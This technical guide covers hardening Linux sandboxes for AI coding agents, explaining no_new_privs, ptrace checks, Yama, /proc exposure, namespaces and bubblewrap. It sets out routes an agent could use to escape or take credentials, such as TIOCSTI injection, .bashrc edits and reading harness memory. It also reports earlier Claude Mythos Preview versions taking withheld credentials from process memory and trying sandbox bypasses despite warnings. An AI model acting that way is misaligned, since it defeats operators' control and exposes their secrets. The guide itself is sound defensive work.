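The no_new_privs flag affects only what a process gains through execve. A process that already has CAP_SETUID can still call setuid and switch to any user. Root in a default Docker container has this capability, so setting the flag there achieves little unless the process also runs as an ordinary user. The flag also does not prevent a process from receiving an open file from another process over a Unix socket, or from requesting actions from the Docker daemon.

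An agent can also get around the flag through a terminal. *Security Policy*, the documentation of a sandbox for coding agents on shared research computers, describes a terminal operation called TIOCSTI that inserts characters as if somebody had typed them. If an agent shares the developer's terminal, it can insert a command for the developer's own shell to run. That shell is not a descendant of the agent and does not have the flag. Kernels since 6.2 can disable the operation, and the sandbox blocks it on older ones.

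The flag also protects an account only if every process under that account has it. If the developer opens a login shell as the agent's user to investigate a problem, that shell lacks the flag because the launcher did not start it. The shell reads the account's `.bashrc`, which the agent may have edited, and any commands there can run set-user-ID programs with full effect. Scheduled jobs under the same UID have the same weakness. It is safer to inspect the account's files from another account, and to give the agent's account no login and no scheduled jobs.

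### Compared with nosuid and an empty bounding set

Mounting a filesystem with the `nosuid` option makes the kernel ignore set-user-ID bits, set-group-ID bits and file capabilities on every file in it. The three limits overlap but differ in whom they cover and what they block:

| | no_new_privs | `nosuid` mount | Empty bounding set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | One process and its descendants, for all files | All processes, for files on that mount | One process and its descendants, for all files |
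| Set-user-ID-root program | Keeps the caller's UID | Keeps the caller's UID | Becomes UID 0 without capabilities |
| Set-user-ID program owned by UID 1002 | Keeps the caller's UID | Keeps the caller's UID | Becomes UID 1002 |
| Program with file capabilities | Runs without them | Normally runs without them | Gains none, and may fail to start |
| Needed to set it | Nothing | The right to mount | CAP_SETPCAP |
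| Reversible | No | Yes, by remounting | No |

The third row matters on the example host because an empty bounding set does not restrict a helper owned by the proxy's account. The helper's privileges come from file ownership, not from capabilities.

A `nosuid` mount covers a case that the other two miss. If a container lacks its own user namespace, its root user can plant a privileged program in a mounted project directory by setting the set-user-ID bit, as well as by adding file capabilities. Setting the bit is easier because a file's owner can change its mode without any capability. If the developer later runs the program on the host, it runs as the host's root, regardless of the container's limits. Mounting the project's filesystem on the host with `nosuid` prevents this too, and build output rarely needs the bit.

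### Containers and the images they run

Docker sets the flag on a container's processes with `--security-opt no-new-privileges`. In Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, the equivalent is `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` in the container's security settings. Kubernetes allows escalation if the operator leaves the field out, and for any container that is privileged or has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Despite its name, the setting blocks only escalation through execve. If the harness starts each agent command separately with `docker exec`, the operator should check the `NoNewPrivs` line in one of those shells, because they do not descend from the container's first process and so do not inherit its flag.

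The most visible effect for an agent is that `sudo apt install` fails. A package manager that already runs as UID 0 with the capabilities it needs continues to work, but an unprivileged agent can no longer reach that state. Some less obvious tools also fail:

- `su` and `passwd`, and `ping` where it relies on a file capability.
- `newuidmap` and `newgidmap`, which rootless Docker and Podman use to set up a range of UIDs. The agent's own Docker daemon has to start outside its restricted shell.
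- The sandbox of the Chromium browser, on systems where it uses a set-user-ID helper. This can break browser tests.
- Firejail, a sandboxing tool that is itself a set-user-ID-root program.

An agent may waste time on such failures. According to *Security Policy*, an agent that gets a permission error typically retries with `sudo`, edits files in `/etc` or installs a missing package. This is based on the developers' experience rather than a measurement, but it agrees with the workarounds described earlier. Their sandbox adds a short explanation of the restriction to the agent's instructions, so that a cooperating agent reports the error to the user. The explanation is more useful with recent versions of `sudo`, because their error message suggests turning the flag off in the container's configuration.

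Installing system packages during the image build, which keeps capabilities away from the agent, also removes most of its need for `sudo`. The flag applies only when the container runs, so it does not get in the way of the build. As a last build step, the operator can leave out or remove `sudo` and clear the remaining bits:

```
find / -xdev -type f -perm /6000 -exec chmod a-s {} +
```

This removes set-user-ID and set-group-ID bits but not file capabilities, which `getcap -r /` lists. Running the project's full test suite in the finished image with `no_new_privs` set shows what is still missing.

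### Replacing set-user-ID programs

Linux distributions could remove set-user-ID programs, and some replacements now exist. In June 2024, version 256 of systemd, the service manager on most distributions, introduced an alternative to sudo called run0, which has no set-user-ID bit. run0 sends the service manager a request to start the command, and polkit checks whether the user is allowed to do so. The new process descends from the service manager and does not inherit the caller's open files, resource limits or most of its environment, so the caller has far fewer ways to interfere with it.

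Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, took a different approach and made sudo-rs the default. sudo-rs is a rewrite of sudo in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. It still has the set-user-ID bit, so an unprivileged process can still start it with root privileges. Rust would not by itself prevent a logic error such as trusting a configuration file from the wrong directory.

If a machine's software no longer needs set-user-ID programs, systemd can set no_new_privs on the first process, and every other process inherits it. This suits a virtual machine that only runs agents. General-purpose distributions are not ready for it, because too many ordinary tools still depend on the set-user-ID bit. polkit, for example, has traditionally used a small set-user-ID helper to check passwords.

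no_new_privs blocks sudo because sudo gains its rights through execve. It does not block run0, which sends a request to the service manager, a process that already has root's rights and starts the command itself. If a polkit rule lets the agent's account start system services without a password, the agent can become root even with the flag set and all five capability lines at zero. An operator who replaces sudo with run0 therefore has to review polkit's rules as carefully as sudo's, or keep the agent process from reaching the service manager's socket.

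## ptrace and reading another process's memory

The ptrace system call can let an agent process use rights it lacks by taking over a process that has them. Debuggers such as gdb use ptrace to pause and examine a program, and strace uses it to list the system calls a program makes. The no_new_privs flag and an empty bounding set don't restrict ptrace, because both act only at execve.

### What a tracer controls

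The ptrace system call lets one process (the tracer) control another (the tracee). According to Harvard CS50's copy of the *ptrace* Linux manual page, the tracer can read and write the tracee's memory and registers, which hold the values the processor is working on and the address of the next instruction. The tracee stops whenever it receives a signal and, if the tracer requests it, at the start and end of every system call. While the tracee is stopped, the tracer can change a system call's arguments or substitute a different call.

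A process that can trace another effectively has that process's rights. If the shell on the example host could trace the harness, it could make the harness open the API key file, and the kernel would allow this because the harness owns the file. The shell could use the harness's groups, capabilities and network connections in the same way. It might not need the file, since the harness has to hold the key in memory to use it and the shell could read it there.

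A trace can begin in two ways. With `gdb -p`, the debugger attaches to a process that is already running. With `gdb ./program`, it starts a child process that sets its parent as its tracer before running the program.

### Other interfaces with the same check

Before one process can attach to another, the kernel runs the ptrace access check to decide whether the first may inspect or control the second. Several other interfaces use the same check, including some files under `/proc`, where Linux provides a directory for each running process, named after its process ID.

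| Interface | What it provides | Mode of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attaching with ptrace | Full control of the process | Attach |
| `/proc/<pid>/mem` | The process's memory, as a file | Attach |
| `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev` | Copying memory from or to the process | Attach |
| `pidfd_getfd` | A duplicate of an open file or connection | Attach |
| `/proc/<pid>/environ` | The environment variables the program started with | Read |
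| `/proc/<pid>/fd` | Links to the process's open files | Read |
| `/proc/<pid>/cmdline` | The program's arguments | No check |

According to the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, read mode is for less dangerous operations and attach mode is for more dangerous ones. The names are a little misleading, because reading memory requires attach mode. In the Linux 6.18 kernel source, the function that opens `mem` requests attach mode, while the one that opens `environ` requests read mode.

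If the proxy on the example host has an open, authenticated connection to the code repository, a process that duplicates the connection with `pidfd_getfd` can use it without obtaining a password.

Ordinary file permissions also apply to the `/proc` files. `environ` has mode 0400 and `mem` has mode 0600, so a process must own the file or override its permissions. It must also pass the ptrace access check, so CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE alone is not enough. *docs,procfs* (Nakryiko, 2025) documents that CAP_PERFMON, a capability for performance profiling, can replace CAP_SYS_PTRACE for read-only files such as `environ`, but not for `mem`. A process granted CAP_PERFMON for profiling may therefore also be able to read other processes' environment variables.

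### The access check step by step

The kernel goes through these steps, in the order given by the Linux man-pages:

1. If the caller and the target are threads of the same process, the kernel allows access.
2. The kernel compares IDs. The caller's UID must equal the target's real, effective and saved UIDs, and its GID must equal all three of the target's GIDs. For the `/proc` files, the kernel uses the caller's filesystem IDs, and for ptrace itself the real ones. If any ID differs, the caller needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace.
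3. The kernel refuses if the target is not dumpable, unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE there.
4. The kernel compares capabilities. The two processes must be in the same user namespace, and the caller must have every capability in the target's permitted set. CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace again removes the requirement.
5. Other security modules, such as Yama or SELinux, can still refuse.

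For two different processes, the whole check comes down to this:

```
(CAP_SYS_PTRACE or (same IDs and dumpable and no extra capabilities))
and no security module objects
```

A process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can therefore bypass three separate tests. On the example host, a shell with this capability could read the memory of the harness, the proxy and the developer's browser, whatever UIDs they ran under.

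The ID comparison makes separate UIDs effective. The shell runs as UID 1003 and the harness as UID 1001, so the check fails at step 2 and the shell cannot trace the harness. The group that the developer and the shell share for `/srv/project` makes no difference, because the UIDs must match too. A set-user-ID-root program that the shell starts without no_new_privs has the UIDs (1003, 0, 0), so the shell cannot trace it either.

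The dumpable flag originally determined whether the kernel may write a process's memory to a file, called a core dump, when the process crashes. The kernel also clears the flag when a process changes its effective UID, to protect data left in memory from before the change. After the example launcher switches from root to UID 1003, its IDs match those of every other agent process, but its memory may still contain something it read as root. The cleared flag prevents other agent processes from reading that memory until the launcher calls execve to run the shell. The kernel then discards the launcher's memory and normally makes the process dumpable again.

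The capability comparison stops a process from using a capability it lacks by tracing a process that has it. If the project's test server runs under UID 1003 with CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, a shell with the same UID and no capabilities cannot trace it.

But the comparison covers only the permitted set, not the bounding set, the no_new_privs flag or any seccomp filter. A login shell that the developer opens under the agent's account has an empty permitted set, like the agent's shell, but none of the launcher's limits. If no other check blocks it, an agent process can attach to the login shell and act through it without those limits.

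User namespaces can make the check stricter or weaker. If a sandbox puts the shell in a new user namespace and leaves the harness outside, the shell fails the capability comparison even when both have the same UID on the host. This protects the harness's memory and environment. The opposite arrangement, with the harness inside the new namespace and the shell outside under the same UID, is dangerous. A process outside a user namespace has all capabilities inside it if it runs under the UID that created the namespace, so the shell has CAP_SYS_PTRACE over the harness. The Linux man-pages warn that a process that sandboxes itself with a user namespace inadvertently weakens Yama's protection.

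### Yama and the difference between read and attach

On a traditional Unix system, any process can examine the memory of other processes with the same UID. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* gives the example of a compromised chat program that attaches to the user's browser or SSH session to extract more credentials. Yama is a security module that restricts this, and the file `/proc/sys/kernel/yama/ptrace_scope` controls it:

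| Value | Who may attach, if the rest of the check passes | `gdb ./program` | `gdb -p` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any process | Works | Works |
| 1 | An ancestor of the target, a process the target has named, or a holder of CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Works | Normally needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 2 | Only a holder of CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 3 | Nobody | Fails | Fails |

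Yama's default is 1, but a distribution can choose another value, so an operator should check `/proc/sys/kernel/yama/ptrace_scope`. The setting applies to the whole machine, including its containers. Changing it requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE on the host, and once it is set to 3, nobody can change it until the machine reboots.

Value 1 suits a harness fairly well. The shell is not an ancestor of the harness, so it cannot attach to it even when they share a UID. But if a script that the model wrote launches a second coding agent, the new harness is a descendant of the script, so the script may read the new harness's memory.

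Yama does not protect environment variables. The function that enforces these values, in the Linux kernel's *yama_lsm.c*, restricts only attach-mode requests, and opening `environ` is a read-mode request. A shell with the same UID can therefore read the harness's environment even at value 3, which stops root from using a debugger.

A harness that receives its API key as an environment variable and then deletes the variable would normally still expose the key in `environ`. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* explains that the file does not reflect changes a program makes with the usual functions after it starts. Loading the key from a file after startup keeps it out of `environ`, but under a shared UID the shell could read that file.

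### Credentials that Mythos Preview took from memory

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that earlier versions of the model repeatedly used low-level `/proc` access to search for credentials, and also used it to try to get around sandboxes and gain permissions. In several cases, they inspected process memory and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including ones for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. In one case, an earlier version altered the running process of an MCP server to try to change the address the server sent data to.

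All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, before some of Anthropic's most effective changes to its training. Anthropic believes the final version is greatly improved, but says the tendencies do not appear to be "completely absent". It counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds in internal use, nearly all from earlier versions. Its automated monitoring found attempts to bypass restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions.

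Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no unrelated hidden goal. Bypass attempts were most common when the model lacked access that its task required. For example, when it had no Slack or GitHub credentials, it sometimes searched the available resources for them. Instructions did not reliably prevent bypass attempts, since some came after the harness had explicitly warned the model not to work around an obstacle.

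An agent process can read another process's memory only if it passes the ptrace access check in attach mode. The processes in these incidents therefore probably shared a UID with the programs that held the credentials, or had CAP_SYS_PTRACE. If the shared UID allowed the reads, separate UIDs would have blocked them, however many times the model tried.

### A flaw in the check itself

The access check itself had a flaw from November 2016 until kernel developers fixed it in May 2026, according to Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026). The kernel stores the dumpable flag with a process's memory. An exiting process briefly has no memory but still has open files, and during that interval the check skipped the dumpable test. If the process had started with root's rights and had since returned to its caller's UID, the caller could use `pidfd_getfd` to access files that the process had opened as root.

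Qualys needed only an ordinary local account to exploit the flaw on default installations of several distributions. Its attacks used `chage`, `ssh-keysign`, `pkexec` and `accounts-daemon`, and the results ranged from reading password hashes and the machine's private SSH keys to running commands as root. OSV's *CVE 2026 46333* (2026) scores the flaw at 7.1 out of 10.

Setting `ptrace_scope` to 1 did not stop the public exploits, because the attacker had started the set-user-ID program and was its parent process. Setting it to 2 stopped them, because even a parent then needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE. A participant on an Openwall security mailing list (2026) also concluded, from tests and reading the source, that both 2 and 3 stop the exploits. The `no_new_privs` flag should also have stopped the attacks through `chage`, `ssh-keysign` and `pkexec`, but not necessarily the one on `accounts-daemon`, which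 already runs as root.

Qualys reported the flaw on 11 May, and the fix became public on 14 May. Somebody soon derived an exploit from the fix, before distributions had finished their packages. Value 2 would have protected an agent host already using it from the public exploits until the packages were ready.

Four days after the fix became public, Horn (2026) proposed patches for a related weakness in `/proc`. The kernel could approve a request for information about an ordinary process just before that process started a set-user-ID program. It could then return information about the privileged program. The patches covered only the easier cases. Red Hat's *Bug 2507148 (CVE-2026-64371)* (2026) records the first part of the `/proc` fix, which covers process statistics among other things.

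### What each remedy closes on the example host

The table starts from the developer's first arrangement, in which the shell, harness and proxy share UID 1000 and `ptrace_scope` is 0. The shell has no capabilities in any row. Each row shows whether the shell can still reach the harness's secrets after one change. The results also apply to the proxy if the operator protects it in the same way.

| Change | Memory and connections | Environment | Command line |
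| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| `ptrace_scope` at 1, 2 or 3 | Protected | Exposed | Exposed |
| Non-dumpable harness | Protected | Protected | Exposed |
| `hidepid=2` | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Separate UIDs | Protected | Protected | Exposed |
| Separate UIDs and `hidepid=2` | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Shell in its own process-ID namespace, with a new `/proc` | Protected | Protected | Protected |

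Giving the agent its own UID provides the most protection for the least effort, and unlike the other changes, it also protects the credential files. But it doesn't protect the agent's processes from each other. If the operator gives one command a database password in an environment variable, every other process under UID 1003 can normally read it, whatever the value of `ptrace_scope`. Two agents that work for different customers should have different accounts.

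**A process-ID namespace** works because the shell has no process IDs for the harness or the proxy. The sandbox also has to mount a new `/proc` inside the namespace. If the host's `/proc` stays visible, a shell with the same UID can still open the harness's files there. Container platforms normally do both, unless the operator shares the host's process-ID namespace with the container.

The Linux Programmer's Manual page *PROC(5)* describes `hidepid` as a mount option for `/proc` that controls who can access the per-process directories. With the value 1, users cannot look inside other users' process directories, and with 2 they cannot see those directories at all. The option has no effect between processes with the same UID, so it is useful only after the operator has given them separate accounts. It then hides command lines, which the access check does not cover. Applying it to the whole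 host can break system services that look up other users' processes, so it is worth testing first.

A harness can protect its memory and environment by making itself non-dumpable with one call to `prctl`, as ssh-agent does to protect the SSH keys it holds. A launcher cannot do this in advance, because execve normally resets the flag to dumpable. The harness should make the call before it loads the key, since a process that has already opened the harness's `mem` file can still access its memory afterward. A non-dumpable harness produces no ordinary core dump if it crashes, and Linux man-pages' *proc_pid(5)* notes that its files in `/proc` belong to root, which can interfere with monitoring tools. Even when the harness has its own UID, making it non-dumpable adds protection in case somebody later starts another process under the same account.

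Once the shell and the harness have separate UIDs, `ptrace_scope` adds little protection between them. It still limits what one agent process can do to another, and it protects the developer's programs from each other. In the earlier example, any value above 0 would also stop an agent process from attaching to the developer's login shell.

**Keeping secrets off the agent's machine** protects them even if an agent process becomes root or exploits a kernel flaw. The operator runs the harness and the proxy on another machine, and the agent's machine holds only the project and whatever it needs to contact the proxy. An agent process that reads all the memory there finds no API key or repository password. It may find a token for the proxy, but the operator can limit that token to one repository and revoke it. The agent's machine must also be separate from the developer's own. Setting up a separate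 machine takes more work than adding a second account, and is most worthwhile when the credentials give access to production systems or several customers' data.

### Agents that need gdb or strace

An agent that fixes crashes in C or C++ programs has a legitimate use for a debugger. At value 1, it can start programs under gdb or strace, which covers most of this work. It normally cannot attach to a test server that it started earlier, because the debugger would have to be an ancestor of the server, and starting both from the same shell makes them siblings.

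The agent can restart the server under the debugger instead. If the fault appears only after the server has run for hours, the server can name a permitted tracer by calling `prctl` with PR_SET_PTRACER. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the crash handlers of Chromium and Firefox use this call. A debug build can also let any process that passes the rest of the check trace it. On the example host, these are mainly processes under UID 1003.

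Value 2 prevents ordinary users from tracing even programs they have just started. It can also break LeakSanitizer, a ptrace-based tool that many C and C++ test suites use to find memory leaks. Qualys lists further effects on `perf record -p`, browser crash reporters, some container debugging functions and CRIU, a tool that saves and restores running processes. In the Linux kernel source, only value 3 stays locked until a reboot, although Qualys warns that any raised value does. An operator can therefore use 2 until a patch arrives and then return to 1.

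Granting CAP_SYS_PTRACE is usually the wrong way to get gdb working. On the host, it would expose the harness, the proxy and the developer's programs to the agent. In an ordinary container, it exposes only the processes visible there. But if the harness runs in the same container, the agent can read the API key even if the harness has a different UID and is non-dumpable. The capability is less of a concern in a container that has its own user and process-ID namespaces and contains only agent processes.

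For most coding agents, running the agent and its harness under separate UIDs with `ptrace_scope` set to 1 protects the harness and still lets the agent use a debugger. An agent that never debugs compiled programs can run on a host with the value set to 2. If an agent regularly attaches to running processes, the value can safely be 0 in a virtual machine that holds no secrets and runs only that agent.

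## mount and user namespaces

To open a file, a process needs permission and a path that leads to the file, and the available paths depend on what is mounted. Many agent sandboxes on Linux use mounts to give the agent's shell a file tree that omits the SSH keys, the API key and the rest of the developer's home directory. Such a sandbox works only if the process inside cannot change those mounts.

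### What mount does

The mount system call attaches a filesystem, such as a disk partition or an area of memory, to a directory. This hides the directory's existing contents until the filesystem is unmounted. With other flags, the same call can make an existing file or directory appear in a second place (a bind mount) or change the options of an existing mount, for example from read-only to writable (a remount).

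A new mount namespace starts with a copy of its creator's mounts, and a sandbox can rearrange that copy. On the example host, a sandbox might make everything except `/srv/project` read-only, mount an empty directory over `/home`, and mount `/dev/null` over `/srv/project/.env`, a settings file with a database password.

These mounts matter most when the shell runs under the developer's UID, as it does in many sandboxes that start without root. The permission bits then allow the shell to read the SSH keys, and only the empty directory mounted over `/home` stops it. A shell under UID 1003 would also have to get past the permissions.

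A process that can change mounts has three main ways to undo the sandbox:

| What the process does | What it gains | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remounts a read-only tree as writable | Write access, as far as file permissions allow | CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns its mount namespace, and no lock on the read-only flag |
| Unmounts whatever covers a path | The files underneath | The same capability, and no lock on the mount |
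| Attaches the host's disk to a directory of its own | The disk's whole tree, including what the sandbox left out | CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the host's initial user namespace, and access to the disk's device |

The ownership rule in the last column comes from the Linux man page *user_namespaces(7)*. When a process creates a mount, network or other namespace, the kernel permanently records the process's user namespace as the owner of the new one. When the kernel later checks permissions on the new namespace's resources, it checks for capabilities in the owning user namespace.

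A default Docker container has no user namespace of its own, so its mounts belong to the host's initial user namespace. Root in the container cannot do any of the three things because Docker withholds CAP_SYS_ADMIN. If an operator adds that capability so an agent can test software that mounts filesystems, the first two become possible, and only the device rules and any remaining filters prevent the third.

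### Newer calls that do the same work

Linux 5.2 divided the work of mount among several new system calls, and Linux 5.12 added `mount_setattr`. The old call still works, so most jobs can now be done in two ways:

| Job | Newer calls |
| --- | --- |
| Mount a filesystem | `fsopen`, `fsconfig` and `fsmount`, then `move_mount` |
| Make a bind mount | `open_tree` with its clone flag, then `move_mount` |
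| Move a mount | `move_mount` |
| Make a mount writable or change how it shares events | `mount_setattr` |
| Change the options of a mounted filesystem | `fspick`, then `fsconfig` |

A seccomp filter that refuses only `mount` therefore still allows every job in the table. Adding `move_mount` to the filter is not enough, because `fsmount` and `open_tree` return a handle to an unattached mount, and a process can read files through that handle without attaching the mount. Unmounting and changing the root have their own calls, `umount2` and `pivot_root`. New kernels also add calls, such as `open_tree_attr` in Linux 6.15.

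The capability check is more reliable here than a list of system call names. All of these operations require CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns the caller's mount namespace, so a process without it cannot change mounts with either `mount` or the new calls.

### Locked mounts

A process may lack that capability at first and gain it later by creating a user namespace. The kernel prepares for this by locking inherited mounts. Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)* calls a mount namespace "less privileged" if a different user namespace owns the one it was copied from. In a less privileged copy, the mounts that arrived together stay together, and a process cannot remove one of them to see what lies beneath. It also cannot change the read-only, `nosuid` and `noexec` settings that came with them. (`noexec` stops programs on a mount from running.)

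The manual page demonstrates this with the password file, `/etc/shadow`. Root mounts `/dev/null` over it so that it appears empty. A process in a new user and mount namespace has CAP_SYS_ADMIN there but cannot unmount `/dev/null`. The `umount` command reports "not mounted", which is misleading, because the unmount fails when the kernel does not allow a locked mount to be separated. In a second demonstration, an attempt to make a read-only bind mount writable fails with "permission denied".

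The process can still mount something of its own on top of a locked mount. It could cover `/etc/passwd` with a false version, but only processes in its own mount namespace would see that version.

The kernel locks inherited mounts only when the new mount namespace belongs to a different user namespace from the original. If a root launcher creates a mount namespace without changing the user namespace, arranges the mounts and starts a shell that keeps CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the shell can undo the launcher's mount changes. To prevent this, the launcher has to drop the capability before it starts the shell.

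A change outside the sandbox can also remove a cover. Since Linux 3.18, a process may rename or delete a file that another namespace uses as a mount point, which removes the mount there. Many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. If the developer edits `.env` this way on the host, the `/dev/null` cover should disappear from the sandbox and expose the new file with its password. Keeping such a file outside the project directory avoids the problem.

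### Propagation and pivot_root

A mount can be shared between mount namespaces, so that anything mounted beneath it in one namespace also appears beneath its copies in the others. systemd marks every mount as shared at boot because this is convenient for things like removable disks. If a root launcher calls `unshare` directly and doesn't change this setting, mounting a filesystem over a directory in the sandbox could also cover the same directory on the host.

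| Setting | Host's new mounts appear in the sandbox | Sandbox's new mounts appear on the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | Yes | Yes |
| Slave | Yes | No |
| Private | No | No |

Since util-linux 2.27, the `unshare` command has made all mounts in a new mount namespace private by default, but the `unshare` system call does not. When the new namespace is less privileged, the kernel turns shared mounts into slave mounts. Mount changes in the sandbox then don't reach the host, but new host mounts can still appear in the sandbox. If the developer later mounts a backup disk under a directory that the sandbox includes, the agent can see the disk. Private mounts are safer for an agent unless it needs disks mounted later.

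The sandbox also has to remove the rest of the host's file tree from its mount namespace. A chroot leaves the host's mounts there, and a process with CAP_SYS_CHROOT can escape the chroot and reach them. `pivot_root` makes a different mount the root of the namespace and moves the old root to a directory below it. The launcher then unmounts the old root, after which no path leads to the host's other files. Like `mount`, `pivot_root` requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

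Even then, a sandboxed process can use a directory that the launcher left open to reach files outside the sandbox. The container runtime runc had such a flaw, CVE-2024-21626, in which a container could inherit an open directory on the host. Kubernetes (2025) lists it among the flaws that user namespaces mitigate, because the escaped process has only an unprivileged UID on the host.

### Mapping UIDs into a user namespace

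Each user namespace has a map that translates its UIDs to those outside. The file `/proc/<pid>/uid_map` lists one range per line, with the first UID inside, the first UID outside and the length of the range:

```
0 100000 65536
```

For a UID *u* from 0 to 65535 inside the namespace, this gives

```
outside UID = 100000 + u
```

Root inside the namespace is therefore UID 100000 on the host, and UID 1000 inside is UID 101000 on the host. Host UIDs outside the range have no counterpart inside. On the example host, these include the real root, the developer (1000), the harness (1001) and the proxy (1002). Their files appear inside as owned by UID 65534, a placeholder. A process that switches to UID 65534 does not become the owner of these files, because UID 65534 inside is UID 165534 on the host.

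A process can write the UID map only once. Without CAP_SETUID in the parent namespace, it may map only its own UID, as in `0 1003 1`. For a longer range, a rootless container tool calls `newuidmap`, a privileged helper that checks which UIDs the administrator has reserved for the account.

Groups have a similar map, but an unprivileged process must give up the right to change its supplementary groups before it can write the map. Some files give a group fewer rights than everybody else, for example with mode 0707. If it could still change its groups, a process in such a group could create a user namespace, leave the group, and gain access it did not have before.

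The host UID that root maps to affects how much a container escape would expose. In rootless Docker and Podman, root inside the container normally maps to the UID of the user who started the container, so an escape exposes that user's files. Kubernetes (2026) suggests creating a dedicated local account for an AI coding agent and its rootless test cluster.

### One process becomes root inside

Suppose a container tool running as UID 1003 starts a process that will install packages for the agent. The tool creates new user, mount, process-ID, network and hostname namespaces in one call and uses the map above.

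1. The process starts with all 41 capabilities inside the new user namespace and none outside it. The map is still empty, so the process sees its own UID as 65534 and cannot change it.
2. `newuidmap` writes the map.
3. The process switches to GID 0 and UID 0, and the host's kernel now treats it as UID 100000.
4. The process runs the package manager. Because its UID inside is 0, it keeps its capabilities at execve. If it had skipped the third step, it would have lost them, like any process with a nonzero UID.

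It can now do many things that root can do, but only to resources that its user namespace controls:

| What it tries | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give one of the container's files to UID 1000 inside | Works | The map covers the file's owner and group |
| Mount a memory filesystem or a new `/proc` | Works | Its user namespace owns the mount and process-ID namespaces |
| Set its hostname or configure its network interfaces | Works | Its user namespace owns those namespaces too |
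| Read the host's `/etc/shadow` through a bind mount | Fails | The map does not cover the host's root, so CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE has no effect on the file |
| Stop the harness | Fails | The harness belongs to another UID, outside the namespace |
| Mount a disk partition | Fails | This takes CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the initial user namespace |
| Load a kernel module, set the clock or create a device file | Fails | No namespace controls these operations, so they also take a capability in the initial one |

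The process can configure a network interface only because it has its own network namespace. In the host's network namespace, the attempt would fail because the initial user namespace owns the interfaces. Sandbox tools therefore create several namespaces together. The kernel always creates the user namespace first so that it owns the others.

The map also applies to set-user-ID programs. If it covers a program's owner, the process takes on the corresponding UID; otherwise, the kernel ignores the set-user-ID bit, as it would on a `nosuid` mount. Under this map, the host's `sudo` would therefore run without giving the caller root, even inside the namespace.

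### What its files look like on the host

A file that this process creates as root belongs to UID 100000 on the host. The developer sees that number in `ls -l` and may be unable to edit the file. The process also has trouble accessing `/srv/project`, because UID 100000 is neither the owner nor a member of the shared group.

According to Kubernetes (2026), early versions of its user namespace support had to change the owner of every file in a volume before a container could use it, which made containers with large volumes slow to start. Since Linux 5.12, the kernel can use ID-mapped mounts to translate IDs at the mount instead, leaving the owners recorded on disk unchanged.

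Kubernetes uses ID-mapped mounts for its volumes. According to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, files in them get the same owners as they would without a user namespace. A file that container root creates in a mounted host directory therefore belongs to the host's UID 0 on disk, so container root can put a set-user-ID-root program there. The directory needs the same `nosuid` precaution on the host as one shared with a container that has no user namespace.

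### Why no_new_privs does not prevent this

The no_new_privs flag limits the privileges a process can gain by executing a program. It does not apply to the capabilities a process gains by creating a user namespace, because those come from `clone` or `unshare`, before any program is executed. Since Linux 3.8, a process has needed no capability to create a user namespace, according to the Linux man-pages. Emptying the capability bounding set beforehand doesn't help either, because the process starts in the new namespace with a full bounding set and its securebits reset to their defaults.

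An agent process that started correctly, with all five capability lines at zero, may later show `CapEff: 000001ffffffffff` because it has created a user namespace. An operator can mistake this for a full set of capabilities in the initial namespace. The process's `uid_map` file helps to distinguish the two cases. When read from the host, it contains `0 0 4294967295` for a process in the initial namespace and `0 100000 65536` for a process in a namespace with the earlier map.

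The kernel's developers consider the gain in privilege acceptable because no program that the process runs inside the namespace can obtain more privilege than the namespace's own root has. Some operations that are unsafe for ordinary users, such as chroot, are therefore safe there. A set-user-ID program that is tricked can give the process at most root in that namespace, which the process already had.

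### How bubblewrap builds a sandbox

Bubblewrap (`bwrap`) is a small program that builds a sandbox from these parts. Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications, uses it, and so do several coding agents. According to Debian, `bwrap` can be an ordinary unprivileged program wherever users may create user namespaces. Elsewhere it must be set-user-ID-root, which adds another program of the kind no_new_privs is meant to disable.

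In its unprivileged form, it works roughly as follows:

1. It sets no_new_privs and creates a child process in new user and mount namespaces, plus any others that the caller requested.
2. It maps the caller's UID to itself, so a shell started by UID 1003 still sees 1003.
3. It marks all mounts as slave, so that its own changes do not reach the host.
4. It creates an empty root in memory and bind-mounts the host paths that the caller listed, read-only or writable.
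5. It switches to the new root with `pivot_root` and unmounts the old one.
6. It drops its capabilities and runs the command.

A sandbox for the shell on the example host could look like this, on a distribution that keeps its programs and libraries under `/usr`:

```
bwrap --unshare-user --disable-userns --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc \
      --ro-bind /usr /usr --ro-bind /etc /etc \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib \
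      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /srv/project /srv/project --chdir /srv/project \
      --new-session bash
```

Nothing under `/home` appears in the sandbox, because the command does not list it. A path left out by mistake is therefore missing rather than exposed, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires. The command keeps the host's network namespace so that the shell can reach the proxy, and firewall rules for UID 1003 still apply.

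The shell has no capabilities in the user namespace that owns its mounts, so it cannot change them. `--disable-userns` also prevents it from creating another user namespace. Without that option, it could create one and regain a full set of capabilities there. The inherited mounts would be locked, so the hidden files would stay hidden, but the shell could reach more kernel code.

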